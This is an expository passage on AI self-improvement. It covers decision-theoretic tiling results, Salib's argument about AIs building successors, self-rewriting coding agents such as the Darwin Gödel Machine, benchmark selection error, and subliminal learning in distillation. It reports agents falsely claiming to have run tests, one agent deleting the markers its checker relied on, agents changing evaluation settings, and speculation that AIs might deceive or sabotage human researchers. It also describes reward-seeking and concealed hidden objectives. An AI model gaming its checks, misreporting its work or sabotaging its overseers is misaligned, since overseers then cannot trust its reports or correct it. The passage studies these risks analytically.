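dollars on average. After the coin lands heads, paying is a pure loss, so most agents would refuse. An agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

Updateless decision theory removes the conflict. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how things turned out, so it pays. One version chooses all its future responses in a single calculation, and it is easy to prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this version isn't Vingean, because it settles every later choice in advance. Demski and colleagues' main theorem covers a version that chooses each response only when it needs it.

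Let *V* be the value the agent expects, and let *m* be an action that rewrites its response to one future situation, forcing it to do *r*. The proof has four steps:

1. *V*(*m*) equals the value of doing everything *m* does apart from the rewriting, and then doing *r* anyway.
2. This is no more than the value of the best action now combined with the best response later.
3. That in turn is no more than the value of the best action now combined with whatever the agent will choose later.
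4. The last value is simply the value of the best action now, without any self-modification.

So rewriting can't be strictly better than leaving the later choice alone. The steps depend on five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes only one response and can't force further self-modifications.
- The world rewards what the agent does and not how it came to do it.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available one.
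- The best response to one situation, considered by itself, also fits with the best response to the other.
- The agent is certain that it will go on using the same decision procedure.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as severe. The third assumption is the hardest to accept. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The fourth rules out some ordinary situations. For example, an agent might have to press a green or a red button twice, without remembering its first choice, and win $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, although two greens would be better.

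*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the third assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices, and shows that such an error carries over to the result without growing. As the agent learns, the average error falls to zero. This is progress, but the average can fall to zero even if serious errors never stop. An agent that makes a serious error at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on will have made only seven after a million steps, an average of 0.000007 per step. A single one may do permanent harm if it leads the agent to accept a rewrite that nobody can undo.

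Trust in this sense also means only that the agent sees no reason to change its successor. If the tank machine wrongly believes that overflows are harmless, it will trust a successor that believes the same. A theorem of this kind can help preserve a good property that an agent already has, but people still have to find out whether the agent has it.

### Systems that don't choose by proof

The obvious objection is that real AI systems don't prove an action is good before taking it. Coding agents mostly rely on tests, and people revise their opinions all the time without considering Löb's theorem. On this view, the obstacle applies only to an unusual design that nobody is going to build.

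Löb's theorem doesn't stop anyone from training a neural network or adopting its successor, but giving up on proof doesn't justify trusting that successor. A language model that judges its successor relies on its own judgment, so if the two share a blind spot, it will approve the successor for the same reason it misses its own fault. The formal work shows that even an agent with perfect access to its own code and no doubts about its axioms can't justify trusting a successor just because the two reason alike. An agent that relies on rough judgment is unlikely to do better.

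*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the obstacle to language models and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That seems sensible, but small risks at each handover can add up over a long chain. Milawa's fixed standard of proof prevents this.

A related limit applies to any automatic check, including one based on tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check that always stops and answers yes or no can accept every successor that is a real improvement and reject all others. Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints a 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current program prints 0. A proposed successor runs the check on itself, then prints 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check must therefore either accept a program that is no better than the current one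 or reject a real improvement.

A gate that tosses coins can't provide the guarantees either, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely answer. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees are possible if the gate has a finite list of candidates and scores only what each one does within a time limit, because it can then run them all. But the guarantees cover only this limited score. Each new version might do a little better during an hour-long test and a little worse from then on, so that the score rises in every generation while the system gets worse.

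This result rules out only a gate that never makes either kind of mistake. A gate can still keep out bad successors if it is strict enough to reject many good ones too, as in the Gödel machine. The practical question is how much improvement a developer will give up for that protection, especially when a competitor uses a looser gate.

### Would an AI want to build its successor?

Human developers worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because it might not share their goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI would have the same worry about its own successor, and would therefore have good reason not to build one unless it could align the successor with its goals. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" only to describe how such an AI would behave.

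Salib gives the example of an AI that developers have rewarded for making paper clips. It could give its successor the same reward, but if the reward counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the successor will be a stronger competitor. Even a shared reward isn't enough, because an AI can learn a goal that merely went along with reward in training. Suppose the first AI learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor finds that casting them is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but not in the way the first AI values. Something similar happened in an experiment Salib cites, in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

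Salib thinks what happens next depends on the order in which AI becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk, and align a successor.

| Order | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Risk first | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result |
| Improvement, then risk, then alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses |
| Improvement, then alignment, then risk | Improves without a pause |
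| Alignment first | Improves as soon as it can |

He expects AIs to understand the arguments about AI risk first, then become able to improve AI, and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the risk arguments, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. If AIs did solve alignment early, he argues, it would have to be fairly easy, and people would probably solve it too.

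Several replies seem strong, the first being that developers don't have to wait for an AI to want to improve itself. In a forum discussion, *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively…*, one commenter argues that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that this has already begun. When Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't much good at AI research. Companies now use their models for part of that research, and although the models can still explain the risk, they evidently don't refuse the work because of it.

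Salib also considers that people might continue anyway. He suggests that AIs might coordinate more easily than humans, for example by showing each other their code, and might hold back human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their programs. This would be a strange kind of safety, because it depends on AIs deceiving the people in charge of them and works only if they happen to use the deception to prevent something worse.

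Another reply is that some improvements carry little risk for the AI's goals. It might find a faster way to do the same calculations and prove the results identical, as verified compilers and Milawa allow for some kinds of program. Salib answers that even a faster copy may face different opportunities and develop different priorities, and that building better hardware would be slow and easy for people to notice. The point about hardware is reasonable, but a software change that halves the running time requires no new hardware.

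Some readers also objected that an AI changing itself isn't the same as creating a rival. Salib replied that the danger is the same, because if the changed AI has different goals, it will want to keep them and won't change back.

Salib's argument also treats the risk of misalignment as nearly enough to rule out building a successor, but an AI might accept that risk if the expected gain were large enough. Suppose the AI values staying as it is at 1, a successor that shares its goals at 100, and one that doesn't at 0. Building the successor is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that it will share those goals. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. He gives this as a reason for AIs to obstruct new models, but it also lowers the value of staying the same, which makes building a successor more attractive. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't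 AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view to Salib's for a similar reason, that almost any goal is easier to achieve for an AI that has made itself smarter.

If an AI does hold off on building successors, it will do so only until it learns to align them. Salib hopes that people will solve alignment first, and thinks they plausibly could if the AI has roughly human ability. If the AI solves it first, it can build successors that reliably keep its own goals, including any that its developers never intended and haven't noticed.

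## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and are selected by test score

Some coding agents already rewrite their own software. A program runs each new version on a set of coding tasks and counts how many it solves, and the developers don't ask for a proof that the version is better. This method works for changes that nobody could prove anything about, but a high score can also come from luck or a fault in the scoring.

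### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model its instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and determines what happens to the results. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which agents rewrite this program. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights never change.

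Their main experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. Tests that the agent can't see decide whether each fix works. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, but its editing tool could only view or overwrite a whole file at a time. Each round then went like this:

1. A fixed rule picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
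2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent made this change to a copy of its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more.
5. A child that could still edit code joined the archive, whatever its score.

Only about half of the children got that far. The score mattered in step 1, where each agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

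$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solved 50% and had four children got a weight of 0.10. One that solved 30% and had no children got 0.12, so it was slightly more likely to become a parent. This kept the search from settling on one design too early, which had happened with Hillis's sorting networks before he added parasites. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent but led to a better agent.

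After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score on a sample of 50 tasks rose from 14% to 38%. The agents made changes that a human programmer might make. They began to replace a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, to attempt a task several times, and to have a language model pick the best attempt.

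Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Much of the gain didn't need self-improvement. When the simple starting agent made every change, the best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20% to 39%, which is 19 of the 30 points gained in the full run. Those 19 points came from trying many ideas and building on earlier ones. Letting the improved agents make the changes added the other 11. This comparison slightly favors the full run, which cost about $22,000, while the run without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

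The evolved agent also outscored the starting agent when both used a language model it hadn't evolved with. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, while the starting agent solved 19%. In the same kind of comparison on Polyglot, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot difference seems too small to be strong evidence.

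Answers could also have leaked through o1's suggestions, because o1 saw the hidden tests for the failed task in step 2. Zhang and colleagues checked the records and code changes and found no sign of this. Memorized SWE-bench answers also couldn't explain why the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent.

### How much of the best score is luck

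Suppose a system produces 80 agents that are all equally good. Each has a 50% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks. On average they solve 30, but some are lucky. The standard deviation of an agent's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, which comes to 16 points. The developer therefore sees a winner with a score of about 66%, although it is no better than the other 79. This is selection error. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 20 points for 800 of them, and halves when the number of tasks quadruples.

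Sixteen points is close to the worst case because that figure comes from treating every task as a coin toss. If every agent always solved the same 30 tasks and always failed the other 30, they would all score 50% and luck would have no effect. Real benchmarks lie between these extremes.

Luck can't explain most of the SWE-bench gain. Zhang and colleagues tested the most promising agents on another 140 tasks and scored them on all 200. If the score on the first 60 were 16 points too high, the combined score would be only about 5 points too high. The Polyglot result shrank more on the full benchmark. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% of all 225, or about 29% of the tasks outside the sample. The starting agent solved about 14% of both, so the gain was 24 points on the tasks in the sample and about 14 on the others. Selection error probably explains part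 of that difference.

Small differences between systems deserve the same caution. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, reports that its method scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the strongest earlier method scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. In the example of the 80 equal agents, the winner's expected score would fall back to 50%. It also helps to run the old and new agents on the same tasks and compare their results task by task, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

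Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, sets out what a developer needs in order to trust such comparisons over a whole series of successors. The developer has to fix the candidate and the rule for accepting it before drawing the fresh tasks. Each task then scores +1 if only the new agent solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Lu also subtracts an allowance *b* for the difference between the tests and real use. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of accepting an agent that is no real improvement is at most δ if its average score over *m* tasks is at least

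$$b + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

With 600 tasks and δ = 5%, the square root comes to 10 points. A developer who plans 80 comparisons can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing each one an 80th of that. A 10-point margin then requires about 1,480 tasks per comparison, or 118,000 fresh tasks in all. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer tasks would often be enough, but the version of SWE-bench in these experiments has only 500. In practice, developers reuse a small set of tasks during the search and save fresh ones for the few most important decisions.

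Adding more tasks doesn't reduce *b*. If the benchmark contains only short repairs and the company wants an agent for month-long projects, the developer needs some other reason to think that success on the repairs predicts success on the projects.

The rule for combining results matters too, especially when the evaluator is another AI model. Suppose the evaluator wrongly approves a bad candidate one time in four, and the developer asks it three times. A bad candidate has a 58% chance (37/64) of being accepted if one approval is enough, and a 16% chance (5/32) if a majority is required. As with von Neumann's three machines, both figures assume independent errors, which is doubtful for three answers from one model.

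### Better agents and better makers of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that getting better at coding also makes an agent better at improving coding agents, since that is a coding task too. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because someone who fixes bugs quickly may not know which change to a tool would help others fix them. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), AI coding agents had to build new agents for various tasks, and only 5 of 39 combinations of model and setup beat the average of the human-built agents.

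Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore judges a possible parent by its whole branch of the family tree, adding up the tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed. Suppose every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| Agent | Own score | Its two children | Whole branch |
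|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 6 and 3 of 20 | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| B | 9 of 20 | 12 and 13 of 20 | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The system will probably choose B to produce the next child because B looks like the better ancestor, even though A is the better programmer so far. The method also reduces selection error because a lucky agent's children get their own test results, so its branch soon loses the benefit of the luck.

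The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% and 53.3% for two earlier methods, and used less computing time. Wang and colleagues also proved that a system given exact information about how good each branch would become could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters and that its value is its performance on the evaluation tasks, so even this ideal system would not select for anything important that the tasks fail to measure.

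A branch's results depend on both how good the programmer is and how good its changes are. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The separation matters outside coding. Getting better at writing poetry, for instance, shouldn't make an agent better at editing its own software, so the meta agent has to improve in some other way.

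Their measure of a meta agent is improvement@k, or imp@k:

1. Take a meta agent *M* and a starting task agent *A*, and keep *M* unchanged throughout.
2. Let *M* produce up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants.
3. Choose the new agent, *A*\*, that scores best on a set of validation tasks.
4. Score *A*\* and *A* on separate test tasks and subtract:

$$\text{imp@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A^{*}) - S_{\text{test}}(A)$$

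Using different tasks in steps 3 and 4 keeps selection error out of the result. *M* also stays fixed, so a high value can't come from *M* improving itself along the way.

Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents evolve on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved them to a third job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and measured imp@50:

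| What they carried over | imp@50 (median of five runs) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier jobs it had written a program to track scores and a memory to record what had worked, and both were useful for the new job. Zhang and colleagues also carried over agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that they had adapted by hand to the two earlier jobs, and for those agents imp@50 was zero.

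This is good evidence that an AI system can improve its own way of making improvements, but part of the 0.62 came from fixing a formatting problem. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. When the system started from a good grader that people had built, it raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 60.1%. The advantage of earlier experience also faded over a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

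Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November survey of the field, warn that a series of better and better agents doesn't by itself show that the system has become better at producing them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, propose a strict test. Each time the system revises its improvement procedure, the old and new versions must start from the same system, with the same experience and budget, and the new version must produce the better result. They found that few studies let the procedure change, even fewer showed a gain from changing it, and none of the robot systems they reviewed met their full definition.

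### Finding solutions faster and solving more tasks

A higher score can mean that an agent finds solutions faster, or that it can solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Lu tested this distinction on programs small enough to count every possibility.

Each program combines eight inputs, each 0 or 1, through a tree of seven gates. Four gates each take two inputs, two gates combine those results, and the root gate gives the answer. A gate can be AND (1 if both its inputs are 1), OR (1 if at least one is) or XOR (1 if exactly one is). All the gates start as AND, and the agent has to change them until the program matches a hidden table of answers. After each attempt, a checker either accepts the program or gives a set of inputs for which it is wrong, along with the right answer.

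One agent tried the possible programs in a fixed order. The other used the same order but skipped any program that gave a wrong answer on an input the checker had already revealed. Lu ran both agents on every solvable task, in 16 orders, and did the same for programs with four inputs, for a total of 36,864 paired runs.

| Inputs | Gates the agent may change | Solvable tasks | Average checks, without feedback | Average checks, with feedback |
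|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 81 | 41 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 7 | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.4 |

With all seven gates open to change, the agent that used feedback needed about a hundredth as many checks as the other agent, and never more than 35. On a benchmark that allowed 35 checks per task, it would score 100% and the other agent about 1.6%, even though both can solve the same 2,187 tasks given enough time. Feedback reduces computing by less than it reduces checks, because the agent still has to go through the programs it doesn't check.

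Permission to change more gates, by contrast, can make an impossible task solvable. Take the version with four inputs and suppose the agent can't change the root gate, which is an AND. The task is to output 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1, so the input 1, 1, 0, 0 should give 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn 0 and 0 into 0, so the root gate receives a 0 from the right-hand side whichever of them the agent uses there. The root gate then outputs 0, so no search can solve the task. If the agent may change the root gate, it can solve the task by switching that gate to OR and leaving the other two as they are.

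A proof can sometimes distinguish these cases, though a benchmark score can't. Lu shows that a successor can't solve any task that was previously out of reach if it uses only what the old rules permitted and the new checker accepts no task that the old one would have rejected under the same conditions. The successor may still do by default what used to require special permission. In the eight-input example, an agent that normally changes only one gate can solve 3 tasks. Letting it change four by default raises the number to 81, but no new tasks have become solvable if the old rules already allowed four on request.

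Judged this way, the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly improved its search. Its first agent could already run commands and overwrite any file, so in principle it could have written every repair that its descendants wrote. This is a little reassuring for an overseer, since better search can't get an agent past limits enforced from outside. But those limits are very wide for an agent that can run any command, and a harmful program that was always possible is a bigger worry once the agent can find it in ten attempts instead of a thousand.

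### AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, also evolves programs by score. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones go into later prompts. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve mostly works on software other than itself. But some of that software helps train Gemini, so AlphaEvolve can speed up development of the models its next version will use.

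Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on the company's chips. This made an important part of the training software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. A rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to computers in data centers recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of feeding improvements back into AlphaEvolve took months.

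People chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, which measured something close to what Google wanted. Dividing up a multiplication differently changes its speed but not its result, so the evaluator could mainly measure speed. Google first tested AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling rule in a simulator with past workloads, then measured the savings in its data centers. Engineers preferred the rule to a neural network partly because they could read it and predict what it would do.

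Human experts checked some other results more closely. AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for a common operation in language models, and the evaluator compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. Chip designers also checked a simplified circuit before accepting it. People can do this when a search produces one short program every few months, but they would struggle if it produced thousands of changes to an agent's own code.

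### Raising the score without doing the work

Fresh tasks protect against luck, but not against a fault in the scoring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and they had all passed, when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that didn't make such false reports.

To detect false reports of tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. Each agent attempted three tasks and got a score from 0 to 2, depending on whether the check found any false reports and whether the model had really used its tools.

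Two agents stood out in 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by making real progress, in a line of agents that learned to detect and remove the model's false reports of using tools. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two code changes in its line, one of which removed the markers the check relied on, against explicit instructions. The model still made false reports, but the check could no longer detect them, so selection by score would have chosen Agent 114 even though it hadn't solved the problem.

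Zhang and colleagues had hidden the code for this check from the agents, who gamed the score more often when it wasn't hidden. Hiding it wasn't enough here because the check relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. A record kept by the computer system outside the agent would have been much safer. People found the problem by reading the code change, which was short.

Zhou and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator. The improvement procedure must not be able to read, train on, or change the evaluator's tasks, or change its scoring rule. When people add new tasks, they must also rescore earlier generations or keep some old tasks unchanged, so that scores remain comparable. Keeping the evaluator separate is also a practical problem. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers in July 2026.

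A successor can also inherit a bad change long after the faulty test has gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave hyperagents a contaminated benchmark. Its tasks involved servers with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. In response, the meta agent added a permanent instruction to skip checking that a server is genuine. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after they had evolved further on a clean benchmark. The clean tests probably did little to remove it, because code that skips the check works until someone attacks it.

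In these experiments, only the code around the language model changed. AI companies also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do good work, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart when the grader usually rewards good work.

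In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a test for reward-seeking. If a model learns that its grader prefers one of two equally good ways to write a loop and starts writing loops that way, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer it too. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained models on invented documents in which the grader's preference differed from that of the users or developers. The code a model wrote afterwards showed whose preference it followed.

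They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The run included no safety training, so a released model might behave differently, but the result suggests that selection by score can change what a model aims at as well as how well it performs. Even a score earned honestly on new tasks is then harder to rely on, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader has less reason to do good work when it expects no grade.

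## Traits that pass unseen from one model to the next

AI companies often train a new model partly on text that an older model wrote. The older model, the teacher, answers many questions, and training adjusts the new model, the student, until it tends to give the same answers. Developers call this distillation, and they mostly use it to get much of a large model's ability into one that costs less to run. A company can also have a model write training examples for its own next version.

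In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that student models picked up a teacher model's traits from text that had nothing to do with those traits, much as a compiler can pass on a hidden addition that appears nowhere in its source code. They named the effect subliminal learning. If a teacher has a fault, such as a habit of pleasing its grader, removing all the output that shows the fault may not stop the student from learning it.

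### The owl experiment

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the original experiment, which went roughly like this:

1. Give a language model a standing instruction such as "You love owls. Owls are your favorite animal." This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
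5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

Students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits could pass through computer code and worked solutions to math problems. When they trained a teacher to behave badly in many situations, its students picked up some of the bad behavior from number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, probably including 666.

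*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when the numbers within each response are shuffled. Shuffling leaves every number in the data, so the signal can't lie only in which numbers the teacher chose, such as numbers that people associate with owls and that the filter missed.

Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary English, where a reader is more likely to notice something. They gave a teacher sentences that weren't about animals and told it to rephrase them without changing the meaning. One AI judge removed unfaithful versions, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of the rest. To isolate the effect of the preference, the researchers compared each student with one that had learned from a teacher with no favorite animal. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

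They then gave teachers sentences that insulted their favorite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

| Teacher's favorite | Increase from unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Increase from insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | Not tried |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tried |
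| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tried |

Students trained on thousands of insults to dolphins came to prefer dolphins. The insults themselves weren't responsible, because students of the neutral teacher were trained on the same insults in different words and showed no clear change. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and nobody checked by hand that all the rephrasings were faithful.

### Why the two models need the same start

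The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a toy model with two weights, *p* and *q*, shows the idea.

Both weights, *p* and *q*, start at 0. The model's visible output is *p* + *q*, but *p* alone determines how strongly it favors owls. Suppose a developer raises *p* to 1 in the teacher, so that its output becomes 1, and then trains a student to produce the same output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them together until *p* = *q* = 0.5. The student's output now matches the teacher's, and the student has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls, although its training included no mention of owls.

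In an unrelated model, the same output might depend on the weights differently. If the output were *q* − *p*, training the student to output 1 would lower *p* to −0.5, and the student would favor owls less than before.

The general result concerns the first small step of the student's training. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and $\Delta_S$ the student's first step. *J* records how much each visible output changes when each weight changes, and η is the size of the step. For small changes and a squared-error measure of the mismatch,

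$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The term $J\Delta_T$ is the effect of the teacher's change on the outputs that the student copies. A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change. If the change affects those outputs at all, the step goes partly in the same direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a single step with a slightly different argument.

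*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only near the shared starting weights. It doesn't guarantee that later steps will follow the teacher's change once the teacher has moved far from those weights.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then used only random noise as input to train a student to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs. The student had the same initial weights as the teacher. Over 100 runs, it recognized an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% from guessing.

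At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two were almost at right angles but agreed slightly on about 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of the update that agreed, the student's accuracy at reading digits fell to 10%, though it copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. A very small bias, repeated over many steps, was therefore enough to pass on the ability.

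They could remove the right part only because they knew what the trait was and had labeled digits to measure it with, and an overseer looking for an unknown trait has neither. Another proposed remedy, keeping the student close to its original behavior early in training, reduced the accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

The need for shared starting weights limits the problem. If a company starts its next model from new random weights, the theorem gives no reason to expect a hidden trait to pass through unrelated data. If it keeps training the same weights, or trains a copy of a model on that model's own output, the old and new models still share a start. Readable hints in the data can also carry a trait between models that don't share a start, and Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment in which this may have happened.

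### Which traits pass, and by what routes

The theorem covers teachers whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher had only an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why an instruction also works. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers found that the instruction had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote then gave the student a similar vector.

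Researchers tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared.

This also helps to predict which traits will pass. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the vector directly to an untrained model and measured how often the model then named that animal. When this method failed to bring out an animal, as with giraffes and frogs, the trait didn't pass to students either. The vectors are specific to a model. A vector taken from the open model OLMo made number sequences from another open model, Qwen, harder to predict rather than easier.

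In their language-model experiments, subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training, which saves compute by learning a small adjustment to the weights. It also required an optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Full training of a large model may therefore be less prone to the problem, but it would be risky to rely on that, because Kitkana and Arora got a strong effect in their small network while training all the weights.

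A student model may inherit a trait slightly different from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers various favorite colors, cities and animals, and measured how the student's preference changed for every option in the same category. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other option gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could shift the student more toward green than toward emerald. An overseer who tested only for the teacher's known trait could easily miss the larger change.

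The change may not show up in the student's answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated the trait. Students of an owl-hating teacher never named owls as their favorite animal, so a questionnaire would have shown nothing unusual, although owls had become more prominent inside the network.

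A trait can also pass from one model to another through grading. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the student wrote all the text itself and an AI judge scored its attempts. The student still picked up the judge's trait, and the only channel was which attempts the judge preferred. An old model that scores its successor could therefore pass on a trait even if the developer never lets it write training examples.

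### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

Reading the data is unlikely to reveal such a trait. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model directly. This seems sensible, because the trait may be stronger and easier to recognize in the teacher. But it helps only if somebody can find a hidden trait in the teacher.

Marks and colleagues tested this kind of search in a 2025 experiment called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of people investigate it. The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training and often have systematic biases. According to *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, the model had learned to exploit those biases and to conceal this. For instance, if a reward model gave extra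 points for long answers, such a model would write long answers whether or not they helped.

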